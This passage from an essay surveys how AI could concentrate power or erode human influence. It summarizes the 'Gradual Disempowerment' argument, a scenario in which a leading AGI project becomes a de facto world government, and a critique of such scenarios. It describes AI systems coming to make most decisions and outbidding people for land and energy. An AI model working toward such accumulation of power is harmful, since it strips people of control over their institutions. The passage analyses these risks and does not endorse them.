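Competition may also destroy the decentralisation that its defenders value. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to produce larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early signs of this in retail. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to bake and when to give away samples. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third. These changes came before powerful AI and have other causes too, but AI might accelerate them.

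Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI might grow into a de facto world government without any merger or conquest. Competition law could prevent some concentration by blocking mergers or letting customers take their data elsewhere, but regulators would have to act before the leading firm became more powerful than they were.

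### Losing influence without a tyrant

Even if no firm or state dominates, people may lose their influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition between institutions could cause this without a tyrant or a coordinated seizure of power.

They start from the view that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass on ideas. If AI can do the work, fight and pass on ideas, that need disappears, and institutions that keep people involved anyway will lose to those that don't. This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

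Kulveit and colleagues compare governments funded by AI profits to states that live on oil revenue, which often become less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Suppose a government gets four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on AI profits. If wage taxes grow by 2% a year and AI taxes by 20%, AI supplies most of the revenue after nine years. Wage taxes have meanwhile risen by about a fifth, so nobody need feel poorer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

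One might hope that institutions would keep each other in check, with governments regulating firms and culture restraining governments. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

- Influence between institutions can work against people as well as for them. Tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes.
- Using one institution to correct another can move the problem. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state, while the state no longer depends on them.
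- The same incentives to replace people affect all the institutions at once.

Rivals that all gain by leaving people out won't stop one another from doing so, which is a strong objection to relying on many independent AI systems. But it doesn't justify a single authority, which could find people just as unnecessary and would be harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI systems accumulate, and strengthening human control over institutions, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preserving human influence.

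*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. This combination is questionable because people who are losing their jobs can still vote and disrupt the construction or power supply of data centres. How long they could do so depends on how soon AI takes over policing and repairs.

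### Facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements, but not all.

| Argument | What evidence could show | What evidence can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | Whether AI lets a central office use scattered knowledge well | Whether people should run their own affairs even if a planner would do it better |
| Separate failures | How often models share flaws, and how often rivals contain a failure | Whether a greater risk of dictatorship is worth a smaller risk of runaway AI |
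| Decay | Whether small, modular global bodies last better than empires | How much stagnation to accept in return for safety |
| New minds | Possibly, which AI systems have experiences | Whether a future without people could be a good one |
| Disempowerment without a tyrant | Whether institutions neglect people they no longer need | Whether comfort makes up for a loss of influence |

Two people could agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether it is good. Both might expect that in 2100 AI systems will make almost every important decision while human beings live longer and more comfortably than ever, which is a case of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues would consider this an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends of its own choosing. Someone who cares mainly about health and comfort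 might welcome it, provided the comfort lasted, and whether it would last is a question of fact.
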